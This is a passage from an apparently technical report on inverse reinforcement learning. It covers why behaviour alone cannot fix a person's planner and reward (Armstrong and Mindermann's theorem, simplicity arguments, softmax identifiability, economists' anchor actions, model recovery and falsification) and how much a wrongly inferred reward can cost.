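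An experimenter could try to separate these pairs by letting the person choose the number that the announcer mentions. Someone who enjoys naming prices near that number should ask for a low one, so that they also pay little. Someone who knows they are prone to anchoring should ask for their own valuation, to cancel the effect. If the person asks for their own valuation, the pair that assumes they enjoy naming nearby prices no longer fits. But an observer can make it fit again by adding a reward for naming one's own valuation when asked to choose a number.

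Armstrong thinks the repair looks contrived only because we already assume a great deal about people, for instance that they want more money and can sometimes notice a bias and correct for it. He believes these assumptions are true, but an observer who starts without them does not learn them from the behaviour.

### Relabelled planners pass the recovery check

The planner in the proof of Theorem 1 would fail a recovery check. It returns the same policy for every reward function, so every candidate reward fits the simulated behaviour equally well. (If the fitting program returns zero by default, a test that uses only the zero reward will appear to succeed, but a test with several true rewards will reveal the failure.) An analyst might therefore hope that the no-free-lunch theorem depends on absurd planners, and that requiring successful recovery would remove the problem.

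It does not, because any planner that passes has countless relatives that pass as well. Let φ be a one-to-one relabelling of the reward functions, which gives each reward function a different one as its new name and uses every name once. Define a new planner that first undoes the relabelling and then plans as p does:

p_φ(R) = p(φ⁻¹(R))

Suppose one analyst assumes p and fits the reward R̂, while another assumes p_φ. Because p_φ(φ(R̂)) = p(R̂), the second analyst fits the reward φ(R̂) and explains the person's behaviour equally well. In their recovery checks, both analysts simulate the same behaviour, so the second recovers φ(R̂) whenever the first recovers R̂.

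1. Both analysts simulate from the same policy, p(R̂). With the same random numbers they get the same artificial data.
2. The first analyst refits and finds the reward R̃ under which p makes these data most probable. The second finds φ(R̃), because p_φ does with φ(R̃) exactly what p does with R̃.
3. The first analyst compares R̃ with R̂, and the second compares φ(R̃) with φ(R̂). Since φ is one-to-one, the second comparison gives an exact match whenever the first does.

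The analyst with the negated planner in the now-or-later example did as well as the others because negation is the relabelling φ(R) = −R. If only ten reward functions were possible, there would be 10! = 3,628,800 ways to relabel them.

Real recoveries are approximate, so it also matters whether φ keeps similar rewards similar. A relabelling that only swaps R̂ with a distant reward will fail the recovery check, because an estimate slightly off R̂ is not relabelled and so ends up far from the new target. Negating every reward leaves the size of every error unchanged. Doubling every reward doubles the errors, but their size relative to the rewards stays the same. Adding a fixed amount to each option's reward does not change the errors, even if the amount differs between options.

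Relabellings that add fixed amounts are enough to restore the conclusion of Theorem 1 if rewards can be of any size. For any reward R*, let φ add R* − R̂. An analyst who assumes the matching planner will fit R* to the person's behaviour and recover it as precisely as the original analyst recovers R̂.

The driver in the first example took the bridge on 88% of dry mornings. If we assume an unbiased softmax planner with a precision of 1, the bridge is worth 2 units more than the long road. If we instead assume a planner that overrates the bridge by 12 units, the fitted reward makes the long road better by 10 units, since −10 + 12 = 2. With 100 simulated mornings, an analyst using the first model recovers a value near 2 and an analyst using the second recovers a value near −10, both with a standard error of 0.31.

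The effect of the words "sweet" and "sour" in Armstrong's auction has the same form as the bias of 12 units towards a bridge, though that bias may sound silly. An analyst who assumes that words do not affect bids will recover a preference for milk chocolate, and one who assumes that they shift bids by 4 will recover a preference for dark just as precisely. Psychologists have to choose between the two assumptions on grounds other than precision.

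### What recovery does to the degenerate pairs

The indifferent planner fails the check, as we have seen. For the greedy planner, the result depends on how closely the recovered reward has to match the original. Greedy choices show only which action has the highest reward in each state. A driver who gets 1 for the bridge and 0 for the long road acts exactly like one who gets 0.6 and 0.5. The greedy planner therefore passes if the recovered reward only has to have the same best action in every state, but fails if it has to match the original numbers. It passes even this stricter test if the analyst allows only reward functions that give 1 to a single action in each state and 0 to the rest, because there is exactly one such function for every policy. The anti-greedy planner gets the same results because it is a relabelled version of the greedy planner.

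A little randomness makes the greedy planner pass the recovery check much more easily. If it chooses by softmax on the immediate reward, with a precision of 1, the reward that reproduces a person's behaviour is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes each action. This explanation is still degenerate, since it implies that the person wants to do each thing exactly as often as they do it. But the analyst can now estimate the differences in reward between the actions in a state from how often each is chosen, and can make these estimates as accurate as desired by simulating enough choices in every state.

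*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a similar contrast for people who are still learning what is good for them. If the learner has *no regret*, meaning roughly that the average loss from its choices shrinks towards zero, an observer can in general find out only which action it prefers in each state, because the learner need not reveal how it ranks the others. If the learner instead makes softmax choices, the observer can bound the error in the whole reward function, with a bound that depends on how often the learner visits each state. But the paper notes that the softmax model does not capture bounded human rationality, since a perfect softmax chooser would have to estimate its rewards perfectly.

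If we ranked planners by how accurately we can recover rewards from their behaviour, we would favour those whose behaviour reveals a lot about the reward. The softmax planner would rank above the no-regret planner, regardless of which was closer to how people learn. If a person acted from habit alone, whatever they wanted, the indifferent planner would be the true model of them, but it would fail the recovery check while false models passed.

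### Simplicity as a way out

A preference for simple hypotheses usually gets around other no-free-lunch theorems. In the classic version from machine learning, all methods of learning to classify examples do equally well on unseen examples when results are averaged evenly over all possible ways of labelling the examples. *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some methods do better than others if the average gives more weight to simpler patterns.

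The most surprising argument in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that explanations such as a planner that ignores all rewards, or a driver who loves closed bridges, are simple, even though they seem needlessly complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. This length depends on the programming language, and one could rig a language so that the correct planner-reward pair had the program "0" and every other pair a very long one. They exclude such languages by requiring that a program that produces a planner-reward pair need only a little extra code to apply the planner to the reward, to negate both, or to turn the resulting policy into one of the degenerate pairs. If this extra code never exceeds c bits, the language is reasonable to within c.

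Proposition 7 then follows. Applying p to R in the simplest pair (p, R) compatible with the person's policy gives that policy, π. Three degenerate pairs can be built from π: the indifferent planner with a zero reward, the greedy planner with R_π, and the second pair with both parts negated. Each is at most c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair. If that pair takes a million bits and c is 1,000, none of the degenerate pairs takes more than 1,001,000.

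Proposition 8 concerns the pair we want to find, which agrees with human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong. Negating both parts of a pair adds at most c bits to its complexity. Negating them again restores the original, so the correct pair and its opposite differ in complexity by at most c bits.

Counting running time as well as length does not help much. The greedy planner is slow with R_π because it computes what the person would do once for every action it compares, but the indifferent planner takes only about as long to run as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a faster greedy planner, which inspects the reward function's code and runs the policy only once when it recognises R_π.

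Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because the greedy planner and the zero reward are both about as simple as possible. Requiring the two parts to be similarly complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs. But using the indifferent planner in one group of states and the greedy planner in the rest would spread the complexity over both parts.

### The part without a proof

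Propositions 7 and 8 show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum, but not that the correct pair is any further away. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is (Conjecture 9), and describe their case as mostly qualitative. A stronger case would be hard to make because it would need a formal definition of a reasonable pair, which would probably solve the whole problem.

They argue in part that human irrationality is complicated in its details. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A correct pair has to specify not only that anchoring occurs, but also how strong it is and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and it has to do the same for every other bias in every situation. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail; under the greedy planner, for example,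 nobody ever makes a mistake.

They also argue that much of this detail is not in the policy. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. People within one culture disagree about which choices in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Anyone who splits a policy into wants and mistakes has to take a position on such questions, which adds information. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, without success.

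The assumption that facts about bias are complex even given the policy was already the weak point of the version submitted to NeurIPS. A reviewer called it strong and unjustified, but Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation later persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score. The same reviewer worried about the size of the constant. With a typical simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so a 30-bit difference changes the relative weight of two hypotheses by a factor of about a billion. A constant can therefore determine which hypothesis gets more weight even if it is tiny compared with a million-bit program.

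### Could the correct pair be the simplest after all?

Critics of the argument have built on this gap by describing a case that is consistent with Proposition 7. Suppose that the shortest program for a person's policy consists of the person's planner and reward function. The degenerate pairs are built from the policy, so they have to contain that program and are slightly longer. A search through programs in order of length will then find the correct pair first.

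On this view, the arguments for Conjecture 9 do not support it. The correct pair may be very complicated and still be the simplest way to produce equally complicated behaviour. The extra information in the pair does not show otherwise, because a short program that prints a long number can also reveal, without being any longer, that the number is a power of 3, which nobody would notice from the digits. Physicists have also looked for the ultimate laws of nature for centuries without finding them, but this does not show that simplicity is a bad guide in physics.

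The critics' main argument is a comparison with physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, much as we divide behaviour into a planner and a reward. Physics has degenerate divisions too, such as a law that lists everything that happens, whatever the initial conditions. If the existence of such divisions made simplicity useless for finding preferences, it would seem to make simplicity useless for finding laws too.

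*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers with an imaginary theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour one theory over the other, but this does no harm, since anyone who believed in the angels would make the same predictions as everyone else. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, yet an assistant will act very differently depending on which one it uses. A commenter there imagines an assistant that takes a person's avoidance of heroin for a mistake, because the person would behave as though they wanted it once they had tried it.

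As the critics can reply, physicists not only predict but also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and for that they need the right division into laws and conditions. But physicists can run many experiments to see how the same laws operate on different starting conditions, while an observer sees a person's planner operate on only one reward function, the one the person has. To see what the planner does with others, somebody would have to change what the person wants, or know of cases where it differs.

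### The information argument

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes a shorter case for Conjecture 9. A person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's behaviour, so no one can extract them from behaviour without further information. Armstrong's six explanations of the chocolate bids illustrate this, since the bids alone don't show which one is correct.

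The argument works if the additional information is hard to compute from the policy. We can use the correct pair to calculate how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation. Any program for the pair must therefore be at least about as long as the shortest program that produces both the policy and this list of shortcomings. If the list is complicated and largely independent of the policy, the program for the correct pair must be much longer than the program for the policy alone, so the degenerate pairs are simpler. If a short program could compute the list from the policy, the correct pair might still be the simplest.

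Nobody has found such a program. Defenders of the conjecture count this as evidence that none exists, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If the critics were right, a short program would certainly exist. Given the policy and the length of the shortest program for it, one could run all programs of that length side by side until one produced the policy, then read off the planner and the reward. (If several did, a few more bits would specify which to use.) This takes only a few lines of code, but for a million-bit program it would run for far longer than the age of the universe. The failure of philosophers and economists to find a usable method is therefore little evidence against short programs that are too slow to use.

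The critics have not proved their case either. Many ways of dividing a policy into a planner and a reward function have roughly the same length, and simplicity would pick out the correct one only if it were the shortest. That would be a remarkable coincidence unless the brain contains something like a planner and a reward function, which it may well not. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might have dozens of interacting parts, and we could not tell from its length which parts to respect as wants and which to correct as mistakes. For this reason, some who reject the argument for Conjecture 9 still suspect that simplicity is not enough.

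### Negation is harder to answer

The critics' reply is less convincing against Proposition 8. They can argue that simplicity always favours the correct pair because the negated pair adds two unnecessary minus signs, but which pair has the extra signs depends on the notation. A program that looks for the largest number is as long as one that looks for the smallest, and a table of rewards is about as long as a table of penalties. Any difference in length will be a few bits, and there is no reason to expect it to favour the correct pair.

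A commenter on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares the reward function to a temperature scale. Simplicity cannot determine whether hotter things should get larger or smaller numbers, but heat is still real, so the commenter concludes that we should serve people's actual preferences and not worry about the numbers. Physicists could also swap the signs of all electric charges without changing any predictions. With preferences, though, someone has to decide whether the assistant should raise or lower the number. We can use the planner and the reward together to decide, but only if we already assume that people tend to choose what they want. If they tend to choose the opposite, the number should go the other way.

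In a talk, Armstrong described full rationality, full anti-rationality and having no preferences as among the simplest explanations of human behaviour. Afterwards, Daniel Filan raised the related objection that someone who prefers a thing, in the ordinary sense of the word, is more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that we need a richer notion of preference than the one in his model. He had added an assumption about how knowledge and preferences combine to produce actions, and found that it excluded a huge number of possibilities but still left far too many. Filan's objection rules out the anti-greedy planner, but not the biased bidders in the auction, who generally choose what they want.

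### Where the disagreement stands

Later work often treats the matter as settled. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which presents a method for learning to infer rewards from behaviour, cites Armstrong and Mindermann for the claim that a preference for simplicity is generally not enough to recover what someone wants. Armstrong himself writes that his paper with Mindermann shows full rationality will be a simpler model of a person than any realistic mixture of biases and preferences. But that paper proves only that full rationality is close to the simplest model. The claim that it is simpler than the correct explanation is still a conjecture, and the objection to it still holds.

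The dispute also assumes that the simplest explanation is the true one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), which is about making decisions when several theories fit the data, finds no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. It quotes Sterkenburg's defence of Occam's razor from statistical learning theory, which does not rely on this belief. Roughly, learners who restrict themselves to simple hypotheses can be more confident that success on past data will carry over to new data. This is a good reason to prefer simple models of what a driver will do tomorrow, but it doesn't help us choose between two planner-reward pairs that make the same predictions for every future morning.

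A more promising proposal, from work on defining goal-directed behaviour, accepts a goal as an explanation only if the goal is much simpler than any policy that achieves it as well as the person does. The goal of winning at chess takes a few lines to write down, while a program that plays as well as a grandmaster is long or needs a lot of computation. So the goal explains a great deal about how a grandmaster plays. The reward R_π explains nothing by this standard, because it is as complicated as the policy. A zero reward explains nothing either, because a player who moves at random achieves it just as well. Even the negated reward fails, because a very simple program that gives its pieces away achieves the goal of losing better than any grandmaster does.

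This rules out all three degenerate pairs by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The assumption about the planner is reasonable, but no record of games could confirm it, because a grandmaster who wanted to lose and had the negated planner would have won the same games.

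## What behaviour alone can test

Behaviour cannot distinguish a planner from its negation, but it can rule out other planners if the analyst limits the rewards that may go with them. Without such limits, the softmax planner that many IRL methods assume fits any behaviour in which the person takes every action at least occasionally.

### A reward for every policy

This planner looks ahead. It gives each action a in state s a value Q(s, a), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next:

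Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

E[V(s′)] is the average value of the possible next states s′. The value V(s) of a state is the logarithm of Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)), a smoothed version of the highest Q available there. The planner chooses by a softmax over Q, here with a precision β of 1.

Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, pick any number V(s) for each state, and define the reward as

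r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Adding γE[V(s′)] to this reward gives Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s), so exp(Q(s, a)) = π(a|s)·exp(V(s)). The action probabilities in a state add up to 1, so summing exp(Q(s, a)) over actions gives exp(V(s)). The logarithm of this sum is V(s), as the planner requires. The softmax probability of action a is therefore π(a|s)·exp(V(s)) / exp(V(s)) = π(a|s).

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove this result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* and show that every reward that leads this planner to π has the same form for some V. The derivation does not depend on how π arose. The person might discount steeply, act from habit or choose at random, and the planner would still match every probability exactly, for any γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. One analyst could assume γ = 0.5 and another γ = 0.99, and both would get a perfect fit, so the fit is no evidence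 for either value.

In an earlier example, a person took the later good 622 times in a row and then the earlier good 378 times, which was strong evidence against the patient planner. It was evidence only because the analyst kept the value of the later good fixed. If the state includes the trial number, the reward can change from trial to trial, and the planner can fit this record as closely as we like.

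### What a known planner leaves open

Even an analyst who knew γ and knew that this planner was right could choose V freely. With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of n × k numbers, but the policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent probabilities. With ten states and three actions, there are 30 unknown rewards and 20 independent probabilities, which leaves the ten values V(s) undetermined.

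Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the simplest example of a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly but is generally wrong. They set V to zero everywhere and the reward to log π(a|s).

For example, suppose the bridge gets our driver to work early and the long road gets them there late. The driver takes the bridge on 88% of mornings, and γ is 0.9. They might like the bridge and not care when they arrive, or they might dislike the bridge but like being early.

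| | Likes the bridge | Likes being early |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for crossing the bridge | −0.13 | −9.13 |
| Reward for taking the long road | −2.12 | −2.12 |
| Reward for arriving early | 0 | 10 |
| Reward for arriving late | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the bridge now | 88% | 88% |
| Takes the bridge if a toll lowers its reward by 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Takes the bridge if both roads get there early | 88% | 0.1% |

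The two drivers respond identically to the toll because it changes one reward by a known amount and does not change where the roads lead. They behave differently when the roads lead somewhere new. Rawat and Rust say more generally that rewards that fit the data equally well can give different predictions in a new environment, but that some predictions hold even when the data do not determine the reward.

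Behaviour alone also cannot show why the driver takes the long road on the other 12% of mornings. Economists usually assume the driver has a passing reason that the observer cannot see, such as a parcel to collect. One branch of IRL assumes that the driver values some randomness for its own sake. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that these two accounts give the same choice probabilities for every reward, provided the hidden reasons follow a particular distribution. Other IRL methods treat such choices as errors. An assistant would try to stop the driver from taking the long road if it considered the choice an error, but not if it suspected the driver had a parcel to collect.

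### Adding a longer delay

In the now-or-later example, the patient planner, the discounter and the negated patient planner all fitted a 62.2% rate of choosing the later good, with values for that good of 1.5, 3 and −1.5 respectively. Suppose the later good arrives after two steps instead of one, and each analyst has to keep the value already fitted.

| Assumed planner | Log-odds after two steps | Predicted rate for the later good |
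|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 62.2% |
| Discounting, γ = 0.5 | 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25 | 43.8% |
| Negated patient | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 62.2% |

The standard error of a rate based on 100 choices is about 5 percentage points, so we can usually distinguish the patient planner from the discounter with a modest experiment. The patient planner's negation passes every behavioural test that the planner itself passes, so we cannot distinguish those two by behaviour alone.

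The test depends on keeping w, the value of the later good, fixed. Suppose instead that each analyst may choose a new w for the longer delay. If the person takes the later good 43.8% of the time, the patient planner fits with w = 0.75, meaning that the person waits patiently but the good loses half its value during the extra step. If the rate stays at 62.2%, the discounter fits with w = 6. Whether w should be fixed depends on the good. A hot meal gets worse as it sits, whereas a sum of money may be worth much the same on either date. The analyst can choose goods for which a fixed value is plausible, but can't establish from the choices alone that it is fixed.

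### How economists restrict the reward

Economists have worked on the same problem for decades under the name of *dynamic discrete choice*. They want to predict how people will respond to policies that have no precedent, which requires more than a model that fits past behaviour. For example, Rawat and Rust cite an estimate of Danish car buyers' preferences that was made under very high taxes on new cars and used to predict the effects of lower taxes.

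A reward is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. Rawat and Rust credit Hotz and Miller, Rust, Ng and colleagues, and Magnac and Thesmar with showing, between 1993 and 2002, that choices alone do not identify the reward. Economists therefore add assumptions, often taking the discount factor as known and people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions as correct. Both are assumptions about what this report calls the planner.

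They also restrict the reward. A common assumption is that every state has one *anchor action* whose reward the analyst already knows. In the bridge example, knowing that arriving early is worth nothing to the driver would rule out the driver who likes being early. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serial fiction, in which the anchor action is to stop reading and its reward is assumed to be zero. That seems reasonable, though stopping is worth more to a reader with a busy evening ahead than to one with nothing to do.

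Fixing the reward of one anchor action in each state makes the recovered rewards unique, but it does not test the assumed planner. With n states and k actions, n × (k − 1) rewards remain unknown, which is also the number of independent probabilities in the policy. Every policy therefore still fits, whatever discount factor γ the analyst assumes. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards, and possibly wrong predictions, even though the model fits perfectly.

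A test requires more restrictions than the analyst needs to determine the reward. In the ten-state example, if a formula with five parameters must produce all 30 rewards, the planner has to match 20 probabilities with only five adjustable numbers, and it can easily fail. Keeping w fixed across delays works in the same way. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Abbring and Daljord that suitable restrictions on the reward can even determine the discount factor, if people's beliefs are correct. But a failed test shows only that the planner and the restrictions cannot both be right, so the analyst has to decide which to give up.

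### Watching the same person in several environments

The analyst can also require that a single reward explain behaviour in two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough in where actions lead, or in the discount factor, then either no reward fits both policies and the planner fails the test, or the reward is determined up to a constant. With ten states and three actions, the reward has 29 unknowns, ignoring the constant, and must fit 40 independent probabilities from the two policies. If the environments are nearly alike, however, small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the reward.

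Suppose the city changes the roads so that both routes get the driver to work early, and the driver uses each half the time. The softmax planner then implies that the bridge itself is no better than the long road, and that arriving early rather than late is worth about 2.2, since 0.9 × 2.2 is about 2. If the planner is right, this rate shows what the driver wants, but it does not test the planner, because any other rate would have implied some other reward. A third layout, in which the bridge gets the driver there late and the long road early, does test it. The planner predicts that the driver will take the bridge on 12% of mornings, so a rate of 40% would contradict it.

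Unlike Cao and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann do not assume a particular planner, so their argument that more environments need not help still stands. If the driver took the bridge on 40% of mornings, we could reject the combination of a softmax planner, a fixed reward and correct beliefs. But the driver might not have noticed the new layout on some mornings, or might have come to like the bridge.

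### Comparing planners with model recovery

Before using real data to choose between planners, an analyst can use *model recovery* to check whether the comparison can tell them apart. The analyst simulates behaviour from each candidate, fits every candidate to each simulated dataset, and counts how often the comparison selects the one that generated the data. *Combinations of low-level and high-level neural processes account for distinct patterns* did this with 17 models of how an extra option shifts people's choices between the others. The researchers simulated 200 versions of each model, and most, but not all, of the models fitted their own data better than their rivals did.

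In the now-or-later example, the patient planner and the discounter would fit every dataset equally well if all delays were one step. If we added 100 choices with two-step delays and kept each planner's fitted w, the correct planner would fit better about 97% of the time. The negated patient planner would still fit exactly as well as the patient one.

Like parameter recovery, model recovery uses only simulated people, so it gives no evidence about which planner a real person has. It shows whether fitting real data better would be good evidence for one candidate over another. Even then, one candidate will fit best even if they all fit badly. Suppose a person takes the later good on 500 of 1,000 choices at two steps. These choices favour the discounter over the patient planner by about ten billion to one, yet the discounter predicted 438, which is about four standard errors from the result.

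### Predictive checks and falsification

A *posterior predictive check* compares the model with the person's behaviour rather than with rival models. The analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates behaviour from them, and checks whether the real behaviour resembles the simulations. In the last example, hardly any simulated discounter would take the later good 500 or more times. The analyst could then try a discounter with γ = 2/3 and w = 2.25, which fits the rates at both delays exactly. That model predicts a rate of 41.7% at a delay of three steps, so observing choices at that delay could test it.

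The recovery check already produces simulated choices. Instead of refitting the model to them, an analyst could compare them with the person's own choices.

Whether a check can expose a wrong model depends on which feature of the behaviour the analyst compares. The person whose 1,000 choices came in two unbroken runs switched only once, whereas the fitted patient planner would switch about 470 times in 1,000 trials. The analyst would reject the planner by comparing the number of switches, but not by comparing the overall rate.

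In *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) argue that psychologists rely too much on comparing how well models fit the data. They recommend choosing a behavioural effect that the competing models predict differently, then rejecting any model whose simulations fail to produce it. Up to 82% of the modelling studies they surveyed reported no simulations.

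In one example, people saw sequences of images and judged which of two categories each sequence came from. In one model, the randomness in people's answers came from the final choice, as it does with a softmax rule. In another, it came from the reasoning before that choice. The first model predicted that answers would be equally variable for short and long sequences, and the second predicted that variability would grow with length. Variability did grow with length, which counts against the model with randomness only in the final choice.

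In their other example, people learned which options tended to win or lose money. A standard model, in which people learn each option's value on an absolute scale, predicted that preferences would follow the options' actual values. Instead, people's preferences depended partly on whether they had encountered an option among gains or losses, as a model with context-dependent values predicted.

Palminteri and colleagues consider only the rejections definitive, because later experiments may reveal effects that the winning models can't explain. This holds for a model with a fixed reward, but the same planner may fit the behaviour when paired with a different reward. For instance, if people enjoy avoiding a loss more than the money alone would warrant, a context-dependent preference may partly reflect what they want. An analyst who assumes that money is the whole reward will attribute the effect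 to how people learn.

### Foresight on simulated roads

Kim and colleagues' study shows how much a comparison on real behaviour can establish. It used existing recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Standard IRL assumes that people plan over the full horizon. Kim and colleagues instead trained several planners, each of which adds up reward explicitly over a different number of steps (2 to 10 for the crossing, 12 to 24 for the highway) and relies on a learned estimate for everything beyond that. The planners share one reward for each participant, and a component called the *router* sets each planner's weight in each situation.

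The models were tested on road layouts and traffic scenarios not used in training. Accuracy is the share of moments when the participant took the model's most probable action.

| Model | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Full-horizon planner | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One limited depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Several depths, weights fixed within an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Several depths, weights depending on the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
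| Direct imitation, with no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

The comparison between the two models with several depths is the most informative because they have the same number of parameters. Letting the weights depend on the situation added 0.030 on the crossing and 0.043 on the highway. These gains appear on new layouts, so they do not come just from memorising the training data. They are evidence that a single full-horizon planner, trained in the usual way, fails to capture a regular pattern in how people behave.

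These results are weaker evidence that people plan over a shorter horizon than standard IRL assumes. The most accurate model in the table is an imitator with no planner. By the universal-fit formula, the full-horizon planner could match it exactly if its reward were the logarithm of the imitator's action probabilities. So planning over the full horizon cannot by itself explain the lower score, which also depends on how the method searches for a reward and on how much data and training it gets.

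The inferred depth is also open to interpretation. Kim and colleagues show in an appendix that if the planners' estimates of later value were exact, the number of planning steps would not change the expected advantage of each action. The planners therefore differ because those estimates are imperfect. The router is also fitted directly to participants' actions, so a mixture of policies that differed in caution instead of depth might have improved accuracy too. Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting participants under time pressure.

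The rewards changed only moderately with the planner. For the average participant, the reward from the new model correlated at about 0.75 with the reward from the full-horizon planner on the crossing and 0.86 on the highway. Retraining the new model from a different random start gave correlations of about 0.80 and 0.87, so much of the disagreement may come from the training. But agreement between two similar planners does not show that either reward is right. Correlations can also hide large differences. In the now-or-later example, the patient planner's values of 1 and 1.5 correlate perfectly with the discounter's 1 and 3.

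The learned rewards did not always match behaviour. On the crossing, they favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten types of situation that Kim and colleagues examined, while participants waited more often than they moved forward in six. However, the formula with a free V allows many such rewards. Rawat and Rust explain that adversarial IRL, the method behind both models, can determine the reward up to a constant if the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends only on the state. Here the reward also depends on the action, so Kim and colleagues do not treat it as the participant's true reward.

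They also compared the inferred depth with questionnaire scores. On the crossing, participants whose depth varied more between situations reported less anxiety, with a rank correlation of −0.295. Controlling for task score weakened this to −0.225, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.108). Motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking, had a correlation of −0.175 with the change in depth near a vehicle on the crossing and +0.290 on the highway. With task score controlled, these became −0.245 and +0.423, and only the highway result was statistically significant. The signs are opposite because participants on average shifted towards shallower planners near vehicles on the crossing and towards deeper ones on the highway, and the more impulsive participants shifted further in both cases.

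In the recovery tests in the appendices, Kim and colleagues simulated pedestrians whose mix of depths never changed with the situation, and the refitted variability still had a correlation of −0.24 with anxiety. The link with anxiety may therefore reflect which depths people use overall rather than how they adapt. The tests supported the highway result better. When the simulated drivers did not adapt, the score-controlled correlation with impulsivity lay between −0.19 and +0.11, compared with +0.28 when they did. However, individual drivers' estimated shifts agreed poorly between training runs.

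None of these tests recovers the reward, because Kim and colleagues refitted only the router and kept the planners for each depth fixed. They note that if the randomness of choices changed only near vehicles, it could also look like a change in depth. A difference in what people want could look like one too. On the highway, the deeper planners brake and change lanes more near other cars, but a driver who was keener to get past might also change lanes more.

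## How wrong the recovered reward can be when the check passes

In the now-or-later example, the person values the later good at 3 but discounts it by half, so an analyst who assumes a patient planner infers that it is worth 1.5. Suppose an assistant relies on the analyst's figure and can supply an alternative worth 2 immediately. It replaces the later good with the alternative, and the person gets 2 instead of 3.

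The recovery check gives no warning of this. With 1,000 simulated choices, the standard error was 0.065, so the alternative looks better by almost eight standard errors. The person's own choices might not give a warning either. Discounting makes the later good count for only 1.5, so the person would pick the alternative over it 62% of the time. (This treats the discounting as a mistake. If the person stands by it, the later good really is worth 1.5 to them when they choose, and the swap does them good.)

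The size of the loss depends on how much the alternative is worth. The assistant still makes the right decision when the alternative is worth less than 1.5 or more than 3. When it is worth slightly more than 1.5, the person loses almost 1.5. If the alternatives were spread evenly from 0 to 4, the assistant would decide wrongly 37.5% of the time, and the person would lose an average of 0.28 per decision.

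### When only the precision is wrong

Suppose the person is a patient softmax chooser with a precision of 2, and the analyst assumes a precision of 1. The choices depend on precision multiplied by reward, so the analyst can fit the behaviour exactly by doubling every reward. An assistant that always picks the best option then acts just as it would have if the analyst had assumed the right precision.

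Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this result for planners that look several steps ahead, provided the rescaled reward stays within their method's limit on rewards. Their own learner does lose some of its score, because it also chooses by softmax and they score it on reward plus a bonus for randomness. Doubled rewards make it less random than it should be, and more demonstrations do not remove this loss. For small errors, their bound on the loss grows with the square of the relative error in the precision, so a 20% error gives a bound four times as high as a 10% error.

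Assuming the wrong precision can do harm when something other than the person's choices fixes the scale of the rewards. Suppose the first good in the now-or-later example is a sum of money that we know is worth 1. A patient person with a precision of 2 who takes the later good 62.2% of the time values it at 1.25, but an analyst who assumes a precision of 1 infers 1.5. The assistant would then choose the later good over an alternative that we know is worth 1.4. If the analyst had also inferred the alternative's value from the person's choices, the estimate would have been 1.8, and the assistant would have chosen correctly.

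A prior over rewards can also fix their scale. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested a Bayesian IRL method with wrong precisions in small grid worlds. They used four precisions, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, and tried every combination of true and assumed values with 30 random seeds and 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. They compared how much probability the demonstrator and the fitted model gave to the best action.

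With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed a lower precision than the true one. Overall, a slight underestimate was safer than an overestimate. A likely reason is that a method that assumes high precision treats every action as deliberate, so one slip can greatly change the inferred reward. But predicted choices depend on the assumed precision as well as on the reward, so these tests do not directly measure the error in the inferred reward.

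### Which wrong planners are safe

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define when a method tolerates a wrong planner. Let p be the planner the analyst assumes, q the person's planner and R the person's reward. The analyst observes the policy q(R) and looks for a reward R̂ that satisfies p(R̂) = q(R). The assumed planner p is *robust to misspecification* with q if four conditions hold.

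1. Whenever p(R̂) = q(R), the rewards R̂ and R are equivalent.
2. Every policy that q can produce, p can produce too, so the analyst always finds a fit.
3. Any two rewards that lead to the same policy under p are equivalent, so the method would have worked if p had been right.
4. The planners p and q are different.

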